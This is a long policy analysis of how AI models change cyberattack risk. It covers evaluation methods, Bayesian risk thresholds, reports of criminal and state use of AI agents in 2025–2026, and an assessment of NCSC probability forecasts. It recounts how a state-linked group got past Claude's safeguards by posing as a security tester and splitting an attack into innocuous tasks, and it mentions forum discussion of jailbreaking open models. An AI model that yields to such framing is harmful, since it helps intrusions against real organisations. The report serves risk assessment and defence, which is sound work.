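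Astra's 91.5 percent refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests does not measure the likelihood of an attack. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the model's refusals, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one succeeded. But OpenAI's other safeguards might block the answer, and an attacker would usually need many answers.

### Choosing tests by what attacks cost

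OpenAI's scenarios are about how much easier AI makes an attack, and Google DeepMind had built tests around a similar question a year earlier. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, collected in 20 countries by Google's threat intelligence staff. They grouped the attempts into seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware. They then looked for the stages of these attacks where AI could most reduce an attacker's costs, and built 50 challenges covering an attack from start to finish.

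An invented example shows why the choice of stage matters. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $5,000 goes on gathering information, $60,000 on developing an exploit, $25,000 on staying hidden and $10,000 on everything else. An AI that gathered the information for free would cut the total only to $95,000, while one that made exploit development 90 percent cheaper would cut it to $46,000. Staying hidden would then account for more than half of the remaining cost, so evaluators should test that next.

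Unlike a benchmark score, the cost of an attack also helps indicate whether someone would carry it out. A criminal group that expects to earn $60,000 from the attack would lose money at the original cost but make money at the new one. A state that wants the victim's secrets might have paid either amount. To estimate how many more attacks the saving would lead to, researchers would still need to know how many groups would profit only at the lower cost.

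Flynn and colleagues found that the models of early 2025, used on their own, were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That finding is now out of date, but their criticism that existing tests often neglected how attackers hide and keep their access has held up better. Irregular now tests evasion, and Astra did much worse at it than at exploitation.

The method may miss where a much stronger model would help attackers most, because it relies on records of their past attempts to use weaker ones.

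### Thresholds built on Bayesian networks

In January 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity proposed a way to set quantitative thresholds with stated uncertainty, so that people can see when a threshold is close. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, they criticise company thresholds for relying on benchmarks or narrow scenarios with little connection to evidence about real attacks.

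They use a Bayesian network. Each uncertain factor is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means the probability of the second depends on the state of the first. When new evidence establishes the state of one node, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of the others. SaferAI's risk models use such a network to organise their calculation, whereas the Berkeley researchers emphasise continuous updating from different kinds of evidence.

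A small network with invented numbers has three nodes. The first is whether criminals have an AI that can run an intrusion from start to finish, which nobody can observe directly. The second is whether an open-weight model passes a test on a hardened computer network. The third is whether investigators report an intrusion that AI ran from start to finish. Arrows run from the first node to each of the other two.

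Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that criminals have the capability. If they do, an open-weight model would pass the test 90 percent of the time. If they don't, one would still pass 30 percent of the time, for example because it can break into an unwatched network but not a defended one. After a pass, the chance that criminals have the capability is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 56 percent

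Suppose an incident report would appear 50 percent of the time if criminals have the capability, and 10 percent of the time if they don't, because investigators sometimes overstate AI's role. The report alone would raise the estimate from 30 to 68 percent. That is a larger increase than a passed test would produce, because the report is five times as likely if criminals have the capability than if they don't, while a pass is only three times as likely.

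Adding a node for a large attack within a year turns this into a forecast of attacks. The invented chances are the same as in the earlier example of a conditional estimate, 15 percent if criminals have the capability and 5 percent if they don't.

| Evidence | Chance that criminals have the capability | Chance of a large attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 8.0% |
| Test failed | 6% | 5.6% |
| Test passed | 56% | 10.6% |
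| Incident report | 68% | 11.8% |
| Test passed and incident report | 87% | 13.7% |

A risk threshold now leads directly to a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator tolerates at most 5 percentage points more than the 5 percent risk without the capability, for a limit of 10 percent. The forecast exceeds that limit once criminals are more likely than not to have the capability, and the test result alone would trigger action.

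The table also shows that no amount of evidence about capability, whether from tests or reports, can raise the estimated chance of a large attack above 15 percent, a limit chosen at the start. That figure is the weakest in the network, and only data on what capable attackers go on to do would improve it.

The bottom row assumes that the test and the report are independent once we know whether criminals have the capability. If news of the test made investigators quicker to blame AI, the two pieces of evidence would overlap and 87 percent would be too high. Larger networks need many more such judgements. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and experts would have to guess most of them.

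The Berkeley researchers acknowledge that Bayesian networks have important limitations and need robust data. They apply the method only to phishing and do not propose a single definitive threshold. Phishing is a sensible place to start because it happens constantly and so provides much more data than attacks that cripple a national service.

### Words or numbers

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of systemic risks, which include cyber offence. They may use numbers, words or both, so a rating such as "unlikely, high impact" is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has similar steps for analysing systemic risks and deciding whether to accept them, with separate risk tiers for cyber offence.

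Companies can apply thresholds stated in words quickly. Within days of seeing Astra's results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical, and it announced this the next day. SaferAI's expert panel could need a month of part-time work for a single scenario, and by then a company might have trained another model. Words also avoid false precision. The upper end of SaferAI's simulated estimate for one kind of ransomware was about 200 times the lower end, and a company that published only the middle of such a range would seem to know far more than it did.

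The drawback is that nobody can show a verbal judgement was wrong. The Frontier Model Forum notes that its members' thresholds require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and that developers have to decide for themselves what these words mean. Two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking its own rules. Anthropic (2026) says its new risk reports "quantify risk", but in the contents of its August *Risk Report* (2026), the conclusions about misaligned AI are phrases such as "low" and "very unlikely".

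If developers stated their likelihood judgements as numbers, other people could check some of the inputs, such as how often skilled testers get past the safeguards or how soon an open-weight model catches up. They could also compare two companies' estimates for the same scenario. The overall estimate would still be hard to check because large attacks are rare.

A company could still adjust its numbers to get the answer it wants. In the example above, suppose it argued that models would pass the test 50 percent of the time, rather than 30 percent, even if criminals lacked the capability. A pass would then put the chance of a large attack at 9.4 percent, below the regulator's limit, and the company could release its model without further safeguards. However, critics would know which figure to challenge and could ask for evidence that tests produce misleading passes that often. They can't do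 this when a company only states that the risk is sufficiently low.

It is probably best to keep capability levels as the trigger, because they let a company act within days, and to require the company to publish a range for the added risk soon afterwards. The range would be wide, and some of the evidence would have to stay private. Governments could still use it to see whether a developer that calls its safeguards sufficient is accepting a chance of severe harm closer to one in ten or one in ten thousand.

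## What observed criminal and state use shows

Developers, risk modellers and forecasters have to guess what attackers will do with a capable model. By late 2026 they could compare those guesses with real behaviour, because investigators were finding AI agents in ordinary break-ins as well as in a few unusual ones. The record is incomplete because it includes only attacks in which someone noticed the AI.

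### How investigators find out that an attacker used AI

The company whose model an attacker used has the clearest view of how the attacker used it. It can read the account's requests and the model's replies, which show what the model did and where a person stepped in. Anthropic's reports on misuse draw on records of this kind. But a developer sees only the use of its own models. If a group plans an attack with one company's model and writes the code with another's, each company sees only part of the activity. If the group runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer sees that use. Illegal resellers cause a similar problem, since the developer sees the reseller's account and not the customer behind it.

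Incident responders, who investigate a break-in for the victim, can see what happened on the network but have to infer what caused it. AI agents tend to quickly probe everything an organisation exposes to the internet. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers this activity noisy and easy to detect but warns that future tools may be stealthier. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because attackers used automated scanners long before language models existed.

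Investigators can be more confident when they recognise the traces of a particular AI hacking tool, but this only works if they already know the tool. Analysts interviewed for *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) said that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, which makes them harder to identify by their tools.

Victims' reports contain the least information about AI, although they cover more attacks than any other source. A hospital may know that someone took its files, but it usually can't tell whether a person or a program issued the commands. Many victims never report the crime.

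All these sources are more likely to reveal careless attackers than skilled ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 AI-assisted break-ins, unskilled attackers carry out 80 and skilled attackers carry out 20. If investigators recognise the use of AI in half of the unskilled attackers' break-ins but only 5% of the skilled attackers', they will know of 41 cases, only one of them by a skilled attacker. They might then conclude that skilled attackers hardly use AI, even though skilled attackers carried out a fifth of the AI-assisted break-ins.

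The number of known cases also depends on how hard investigators look for AI use. If a warning about a new tool leads them to recognise AI twice as often, reports of AI-enabled attacks will double even if the number of attacks stays the same.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for spying. Anthropic had noticed the activity in September and named the group GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing legitimate tests and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

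According to Anthropic, AI did 80 to 90 percent of the attack's tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* describes the AI mapping the targets' systems, exploiting vulnerabilities, moving through networks and analysing what it found. The article also says the AI "followed a script", so people had apparently decided much of the attack's structure in advance.

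The 80 to 90 percent figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic could see what passed through Claude, but not what the operators did elsewhere, such as building the software that directed it. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the difficulty Claude handled, since an agent can carry out nine tenths of the actions in an attack while a person makes the few decisions that determine whether it works.

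Most of the attempted break-ins failed. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successes among the 30 targets, and if that means three to five, the success rate was 10 to 17 percent. This rate can't be used to estimate uplift, because nobody knows how many of those targets the group would have breached without AI. A state-backed group probably had people who could do most of this work themselves, so the main benefit may have been attacking many targets at once with a small staff.

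Claude also made mistakes. It sometimes reported login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. So the operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time Claude saved them.

Outside researchers doubted parts of the account. Anthropic had not published technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, that other defenders could have looked for on their own networks. Critics also noted that the hacking tools were mostly ordinary and that an AI company may benefit from a story about how much its model can do. Anthropic had to correct its initial figure for the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to several per second.

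These are good reasons to doubt how autonomous or novel the campaign was, but they give little reason to doubt that it happened. It consisted of a handful of break-ins with ordinary tools, which doesn't support the claim by Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, that it completely changed cyberwarfare. The campaign does show that by September 2025 a state-linked group could get a leading closed model to do much of the work of an intrusion.

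### The rise in autumn 2026

A year later, many more attackers were using AI agents. On 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a language model operate hacking tools. Security testers had built such frameworks to check their clients' defences. Attackers were combining them with cheap, capable open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. According to Johnson, the effects on victims ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of systems.

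The NCSC officials stressed that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach. Compared with a human attacker, the tools were faster and cheaper, searched exhaustively and learned immediately from failures. The officials gave no counts, so their statement is evidence of a rise but not of its size. Part of the rise may come from investigators learning to recognise the frameworks.

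Johnson also quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, who said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In one case, an attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked the agent to find a way in. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a common type of flaw in a web application. Loui's figure shows that the practice is widespread, but it is a count of groups rather than attacks.

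In November, the FBI issued an alert about Artex, a framework its developers had released in July. The FBI said that attackers had used Artex since at least August against organisations in ten sectors, including energy, healthcare and defence. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that some intrusions with Artex went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. These were some of the fastest cases, and without the typical time, or the time a skilled person would need, we can't tell how much Artex speeds up an attack.

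According to Skinner, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in early December that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organisations. The FBI did not name the victims or the attackers in its warning of 5 December. Both statements are evidence that AI-assisted attacks affect many kinds of organisation, but neither includes a rate comparable with earlier years.

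Japan has the most useful numbers on the change in volume. In *Double Trouble* (2026), the news site Nippon.com reported that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from under 7 to about 52.

These reports count breaches however the attackers got in, so the rise can't come merely from investigators getting better at spotting AI, but the reports also don't show how many breaches involved AI. If attacks without AI had stayed at the spring level, AI would account for about seven in eight of the October reports. But one break-in at a supplier can lead hundreds of its customers to report a breach, so the number of separate attacks may have risen much less. Observers think many of the breaches involved AI, which is plausible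 given the timing, but they haven't published a figure.

Disruption to computer systems is an even poorer measure, because a count of outages can include those caused by defenders' own repairs. In November, outages affected Microsoft platforms and several US federal agencies. Officials attributed most of them to technical problems, though the Agriculture Department reported a security incident. According to Johnson, the outages seemed to result partly from organisations rushing to install fixes for flaws that AI had found.

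### The break-in at the European Commission

The best-documented attack of the autumn was on the European Commission, which detected the first signs on 22 October. A spokesperson confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). He didn't name the tool, but an EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, had identified it as Artex.

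The attack disrupted staff systems for more than ten days, including those for pay, leave, medical reimbursements and translation. Some of this disruption occurred because the Commission took several services offline as a precaution. Kovacs (2026) reported in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* that the attack had also exposed the names and email addresses of people who used EU Academy, the Commission's training site. The Commission knew of no ransom demand.

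The evidence of AI use is stronger here than in most cases because the victim confirmed it and investigators reportedly recognised the tool. It is less clear that the attackers needed AI. The Commission had already disclosed two other breaches in 2026, one through Ivanti software in January and one of its cloud infrastructure in March. Both happened before anyone could download Artex.

### What the NCSC's yearly counts can show

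The NCSC has published comparable totals for several years, each covering September through August. The latest come from Constantin (2026), *NCSC annual review*, and the earlier ones from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and TechRadar's *UK is being hit by more cyberattacks than ever before, NCSC warns*.

| Year to the end of August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant | Share of supported incidents that were nationally significant |
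|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

In the latest year, reports rose by 6 percent, incidents needing support fell by 21 percent and nationally significant incidents fell by 61 percent. During the same year, AI models went from failing to complete AISI's simulated company network to completing it. If better test results had quickly led to more severe attacks in Britain, the counts of more serious incidents should have risen.

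The 61 percent fall probably exaggerates any real improvement, because 2025 was unusual. The number of incidents needing support was almost the same in 2024 and 2025, but the share that the NCSC rated nationally significant more than doubled, then halved in 2026. A few campaigns with many victims could have caused the 2025 rise, or the NCSC's staff may have applied the label more broadly that year; the totals are compatible with either explanation. Comparing 2026 with 2024 instead gives a fall of only 10 percent.

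Whether an incident counts as nationally significant seems to depend on more than who the victim is. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. Only 80 incidents of any kind were nationally significant in the year to August 2026. The two periods overlap by nine months, so most of the infrastructure incidents must not have been nationally significant, unless severe ones were concentrated in the summer of 2025.

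None of these counts separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so AI-enabled attacks could have increased while others declined. The latest year also ended on 31 August, just before the rise that the NCSC later reported, so the next review will be the first to cover autumn 2026.

### How long use lagged behind test results

The main events of 2026 suggest that attacks began to rise about five months after a model first finished The Last Ones.

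| Date in 2026 | Tests and releases | Observed use |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones | – |
| June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | Hacking forums discuss how to jailbreak it |
| July | Developers release Artex | – |
| August | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3 | Attackers are using Artex |
| September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | The rise begins, according to the NCSC's later statement |
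| October | – | Breach reports surge in Japan, and the European Commission detects an attack |
| November | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | The NCSC announces the rise |

Most attackers weren't waiting for a model as good as Mythos Preview, so five months shouldn't be used as a general rule. Loui said many used older open models with safeguards that are easy to overcome, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Those models were available before the summer. The newer development was software that attackers could download and run to connect such models to hacking tools and keep them on track through a long attack. Artex appeared in attacks within about a month of its release.

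In 2025, the espionage group used Claude to break into real organisations about seven months before any model could finish AISI's small simulated network. The group had people to choose targets, write the script and correct mistakes, whereas AISI tests models working alone. A test of what a model can do alone may therefore give warning too late when the attackers are skilled.

There is a second lag, between a change in attacks and the public learning about it. On 22 September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that nobody had yet observed such a rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC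 said AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September.

These statements don't quite contradict each other. The first two compared attacks with the huge increase in flaws that software makers were finding and fixing, and a rise in attacks can be "marked" without being that large. Victims also need time to notice and report a break-in, and investigators need time to see a pattern. The rise that the NCSC dated to September became public about two months later, so a month with little news of attacks is weak evidence that attackers are inactive.

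The autumn attacks also provide little information about the most capable models, since evidence from 2026 mainly shows what attackers did with weaker ones. The Astra models that solved Zero Energy were still behind OpenAI's safeguards, and the NCSC expects comparable capability to reach open models during 2027, according to KBY Technologies.

### Why the number of attacks rose before their severity

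AI agents are well suited to trying the same kinds of attack on many targets. In the September article, Martin describes an argument by David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's November post, that an attacker's program gets a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or doesn't. The program can therefore keep trying without a person to judge each result. Defenders rarely get such a clear signal, and a mistaken repair can shut down the system they are protecting, so they need people to approve each step.

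Suppose a hypothetical criminal group working by hand picks 20 promising targets a month and breaks into 5. With AI agents, it tries 2,000 a month and breaks into 40. Its success rate has fallen from 25 to 2 percent, but it has eight times as many victims. Most of the new victims are organisations that nobody would have spent a day attacking by hand, and many are probably small.

To carry out a large-scale attack, the same group would have to spread from one victim to many or disrupt something a whole country depends on, and it would usually have to avoid detection for longer. The frameworks seen in the autumn are noisy, and in Irregular's tests even the newest models had improved much less at evasion than at exploitation. Many criminals also don't want to cause a national crisis, because ordinary break-ins make money and attract less police attention. According to the NCSC's annual review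 chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals.

Attackers often did not need advanced skill because so many systems have well-known weaknesses. Constantin reports that most successful attacks in the NCSC's latest year used known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen passwords or deception. At large organisations, 88 percent of incidents started with an exposed application, a phishing message, a misused account or a remote-access service. Even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had a fix.

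In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests. In most cases, they too got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. The ability to find a new browser flaw gives no advantage when login details are already available.

The abilities of the cheapest adequate model are therefore more useful than the best model's score for predicting the number of ordinary break-ins. An evaluator could identify the lowest-cost open model that reliably exploits known flaws, then estimate how many organisations still have those flaws. The NCSC made a similar forecast before the autumn rise, expecting that by 2027 AI tools would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

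### Whether any attack was large-scale

By early December 2026, at least one known AI-enabled attack had met the reach-based definition of large-scale. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report describes this attack, a breach of an online software provider.

| Event | Reach | Large-scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 | About 30 targets, a handful of them breached | No |
| Breach of an online software provider | Data from roughly 200 customers | Yes, by reach |
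| Breach of the Mexican government | Nine agencies | Borderline |
| European Commission, October 2026 | One institution | No |
| Attacks with Artex since August 2026 | Organisations in ten sectors worldwide | Not as a single event |

The Artex attacks together reached far more organisations than the software breach did, but the FBI attributes them to various criminals and state-sponsored groups. Separate groups that use the same tool aren't carrying out one linked campaign. If investigators later find that one group was behind many of the break-ins, those break-ins could count as one campaign.

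None of the five is known to have caused $1 billion in damage, let alone $10 billion. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which predated the AI frameworks of 2026, had one direct victim. It cost the carmaker about £196 million directly and, according to the NCSC, was one reason the UK economy grew only 0.1 percent in the third quarter of that year.

The absence of a $10 billion attack in the autumn is almost no evidence about whether AI has made one more likely. The chance of three months passing without such an attack is 99 percent at the historical rate, and would still be 97 percent if AI had tripled that rate.

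### Whether capability was what held attackers back

Predicting more attacks from test results assumes that some attackers lacked only the capability that AI now supplies. This is mostly wrong for the ordinary break-ins of autumn 2026, if "capability" means knowing how to do something new. The NCSC found that they involved weaknesses and techniques that people had been exploiting for years.

The assumption seems much more plausible if "capability" includes the labour needed to use those techniques. A criminal who knows how to test a web application can test only a limited number each week, and an agent removes most of that limit. Shaun Williams of the security company SentinelOne told Martin that tools like Artex let attackers find and exploit flaws faster, more cheaply and with less skill than before. If he is right about skill, some of the autumn's attackers may have been unable to carry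 out the same attacks by hand. No published count separates these newcomers from experienced criminals who have become more productive.

In SaferAI's ransomware model, the simulated experts expected even the strongest AI to increase attempts per group by only 25 percent. The NCSC's description of fast, persistent and cheap attacks suggests that this figure is too low, at least for automated attacks on internet-facing systems. Japan's eightfold rise in successful breaches also suggests this, although it doesn't measure attempts and could reflect more attackers or a few shared suppliers.

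For attacks on infrastructure, motive and restraint probably matter more. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in a lecture at RUSI, a British defence think tank, that around 75 percent of the infrastructure incidents in the year to May 2026 were believed to be linked to states. The most capable of these states could already break into such systems without AI. In December 2025, before Mythos Preview or Artex existed, attackers tried to disrupt Poland's energy grid, and the UK and EU blamed a unit of Russia's FSB intelligence service. Constantin reports that 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had worked. AI may help such states attack more targets, but whether they attack depends mainly on what they hope to gain and how they expect others to respond.

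The premise remains untested for the kind of attack that could cause $10 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti argued that most people were kept from releasing a destructive worm by lacking the skill to write elite exploits. The autumn rise in attacks doesn't refute their argument, because none of those attacks is known to have involved such an exploit. But it does show that many attackers will use a cheap tool within weeks once it removes a real bottleneck. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that lone hackers would take a year to notice an open model that lets them write elite exploits.

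## How intelligence agencies put probabilities on the threat

The attacks of autumn 2026 are evidence of what attackers could do by then. Ministers and company boards also want to know what to expect in the next few years. In Britain, the official forecasts come from the NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, which published assessments of how AI will affect cyberattacks in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. All three use a fixed scale that ties words to probabilities, so it should be possible to check how accurate the forecasts were.

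### From evidence to a key judgement

The NCSC's analysts start with a question about a set period, such as how AI will affect cyberattacks over the next two years. They combine classified intelligence with academic research, public sources and industry knowledge, and consult partners in government and abroad. They then write a few short conclusions, called key judgements, and choose a word from the scale to show how likely each one is.

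Secret intelligence can reveal what a government intends, which testing a model cannot. For example, Constantin reports that in November 2026 the NCSC named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and judged that China "highly likely" has the intent to do so. That is an estimate of willingness, about which respondents in the worm study disagreed widely.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check how the agencies reached their estimates. SaferAI published its guess that there are 700 ransomware affiliates, so anyone can dispute it, but the NCSC publishes its conclusion about China without the evidence. In May 2025 the minister Pat McFadden said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor, but the published text contains no intelligence reports and no explanation of how any piece of evidence led to the choice of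 a particular word.

### The probability yardstick

The scale is called the probability yardstick. It comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a UK government post responsible for analysts' standards.

| Term | Probability | Example from the NCSC |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | None in the 2024 or 2025 assessment |
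| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027, if defences lag |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Novices' improved access to networks adds to the ransomware threat within two years |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years |

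Some of these words mean something different in ordinary speech. A company told that fully automated attacks are "unlikely" may plan as if they won't happen, although the analysts gave them roughly a 30 percent chance. A "realistic possibility" sounds remote to many people but means close to even odds.

US intelligence agencies have their own scale, set out in a directive on analytic standards. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and the middle term, "roughly even chance", means 45 to 55 percent. When an American and a British analyst both write "likely", the American may therefore mean a 78 percent chance, which falls between two terms on the UK scale.

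Likelihood is different from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. The historical record suggests a yearly chance of about 4 percent for a $10 billion cyberattack, but that figure rests on one event in 26 years. An insurer might estimate the same 4 percent chance of a claim from a million similar policies. One new attack should therefore change the cyber estimate far more than one new claim should change the insurer's.

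British analysts can rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, but the NCSC published no such ratings in its 2024 and 2025 assessments. Readers therefore can't tell whether "highly likely" was based on years of consistent reporting or a few recent test results, so they don't know how easily the judgement might change.

### What changed between the assessments

The NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025, and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* in November 2026. An annual review with judgements for the same period also came out in November 2026, and the last column of the table uses that review.

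| Subject | January 2024, to 2025 | May 2025, to 2027 | November 2026, to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect | Almost certain: more volume and impact | Almost certain: more frequent and intense threats | Highly likely: more speed, scale and efficiency |
| Methods | Improved versions of existing ones | Highly likely: improved versions of existing ones | More likely to scale up existing ones than to find new vulnerabilities |
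| Who benefits | Highly likely: only well-resourced experts make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely: more states and other groups get AI tools for breaking in | Highly likely: China, Russia and other states use AI routinely |
| Critical infrastructure | No separate judgement | Realistic possibility: more vulnerable, if defences lag | Highly likely: AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack |

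The clearest change was in which skills the NCSC thought AI would improve. In January 2024 it expected unskilled attackers to gain most in phishing and password theft. It expected organised criminals to get only minimal help with malware and exploits, and unskilled attackers to get no help in moving through a network. By May 2025 it thought it highly likely that the most significant development would be using AI to find and exploit flaws. This was a good revision, because the autumn 2026 attackers mostly used AI agents to exploit known weaknesses.

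The judgement about methods barely changed and has held up well so far, but it doesn't mean that AI won't find new flaws. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that, a week before the annual review, governments and companies were hurrying to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped discover in a programming language used by 70 percent of websites.

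The warnings about infrastructure became more specific. In June 2026, RUSI reported the NCSC's view that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. In November the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that they would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on infrastructure. The second judgement needs only one such attack to come true, while the first needs attacks at scale, so the gap of about 20 percentage points between the two terms does not by itself show that the NCSC thought the threat had grown.

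The judgement would be correct if there were only one attack, even on a water company that recovered within a day. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting infrastructure and its suppliers in a year, or about 400 over two years at the same rate. An 85 percent chance that at least one of them is an AI-powered ransomware attack requires an expected number of only 1.9, or about one incident in 210. The judgement is therefore compatible with a very low chance of a $10 billion attack.

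The date is also unclear. "By 2028" could mean by the start of that year, which is 14 months after the annual review came out, or by the end of it, which is 26 months after. At a constant rate, an 85 percent chance over 14 months is equivalent to 80 percent a year, and the same chance over 26 months is equivalent to 58 percent a year.

### Headlines without the likelihood

In November, the NCSC announced the review in its *Cyber chief* under the headline "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", which left out the likelihood. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News used "will face" in its headline and "will likely" in its first sentence. On the yardstick, "likely" means 55 to 75 percent, which is lower than the NCSC's "highly likely". Yet the story was about AI attacks of any kind, which can't be less probable than AI-powered ransomware attacks alone.

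Ministers also leave out the probability term. McFadden told the conference where he presented the May 2025 assessment that AI "is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of attacks. This changed the meaning little, because the analysts had written "almost certainly". Leaving out "highly likely" would change it more, because that term allows a 10 to 20 percent chance that the event won't happen.

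### The judgements that have come due

The two-year period covered by the January 2024 assessment ended in January 2026. In its announcement, the NCSC also cited a related forecast from the National Crime Agency (NCA) that another kind of cybercrime was unlikely to replace ransomware in 2024.

| Judgement | Likelihood | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain | Can't be scored |
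| Novices' improved access contributes to the ransomware threat | Likely | Probably true, but any contribution would count |
| Attackers make more advanced use of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | No clear public case |
| Only actors with good training data, expertise and resources make sophisticated use of AI | Highly likely | Partly right |
| Another cybercrime replaces ransomware in 2024 (NCA) | Unlikely | Did not happen |

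The assessment was partly right, judging by the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group behind it presumably had expertise and resources, but it used a commercial coding tool and didn't need to train a model on its own collection of hacking data.

The NCSC also wrote that training AI on good data would "remain crucial" for its effective use in cyber operations up to 2025. This looks like the assessment's clearest mistake, but anyone scoring only the statements with yardstick words would miss it, because the NCSC attached no likelihood to it. But in the same document, the NCSC correctly saw a realistic possibility that data, expertise and money would matter less as better models spread, although it gave no date for this.

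The analysts had assumed there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative" AI, so their estimates were conditional. A defender of the assessment could say that the reasoning models of late 2024 were such a breakthrough. Nobody can settle this, because the NCSC didn't specify what would count as one.

Most of the May 2025 judgements cover a period that hasn't ended yet. The NCSC thought it almost certain that AI would increase attacks on known weaknesses, and by November 2026 it had. The judgement that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely is harder to assess. OpenAI's Astra models broke through the Zero Energy network without human help, but they started inside it and faced no human defenders. This arguably counts as "development" of such attacks if success in a test is enough, but no public case clearly qualifies if the term requires a real attack by a threat actor.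 Either way, a 30 percent probability now looks too low for the remaining period, though the analysts did warn that "technical surprise is likely".

### Why "almost certain" was nearly impossible to get wrong

The NCSC's best-known judgement from January 2024 was that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks". It wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. But attacks can also increase because of a war, a newly discovered flaw or a higher cryptocurrency price, so an increase would appear to confirm the judgement even if AI had not contributed to it.

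A decrease in attacks wouldn't refute the judgement either. The analysts expected AI-assisted defence to offset some of the effect, so they could say that attacks would have fallen further without AI, and they might well be right. The judgement compares the actual world with an imagined one without AI, where nobody can count the attacks.

Counting only real attacks doesn't clearly show whether their volume rose, because "volume" could mean either the reports the NCSC received, which fell in the year to August 2025, or nationally significant incidents, which more than doubled. Even so, less than a year after making the forecast, the NCSC (2024) said in its annual review that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks.

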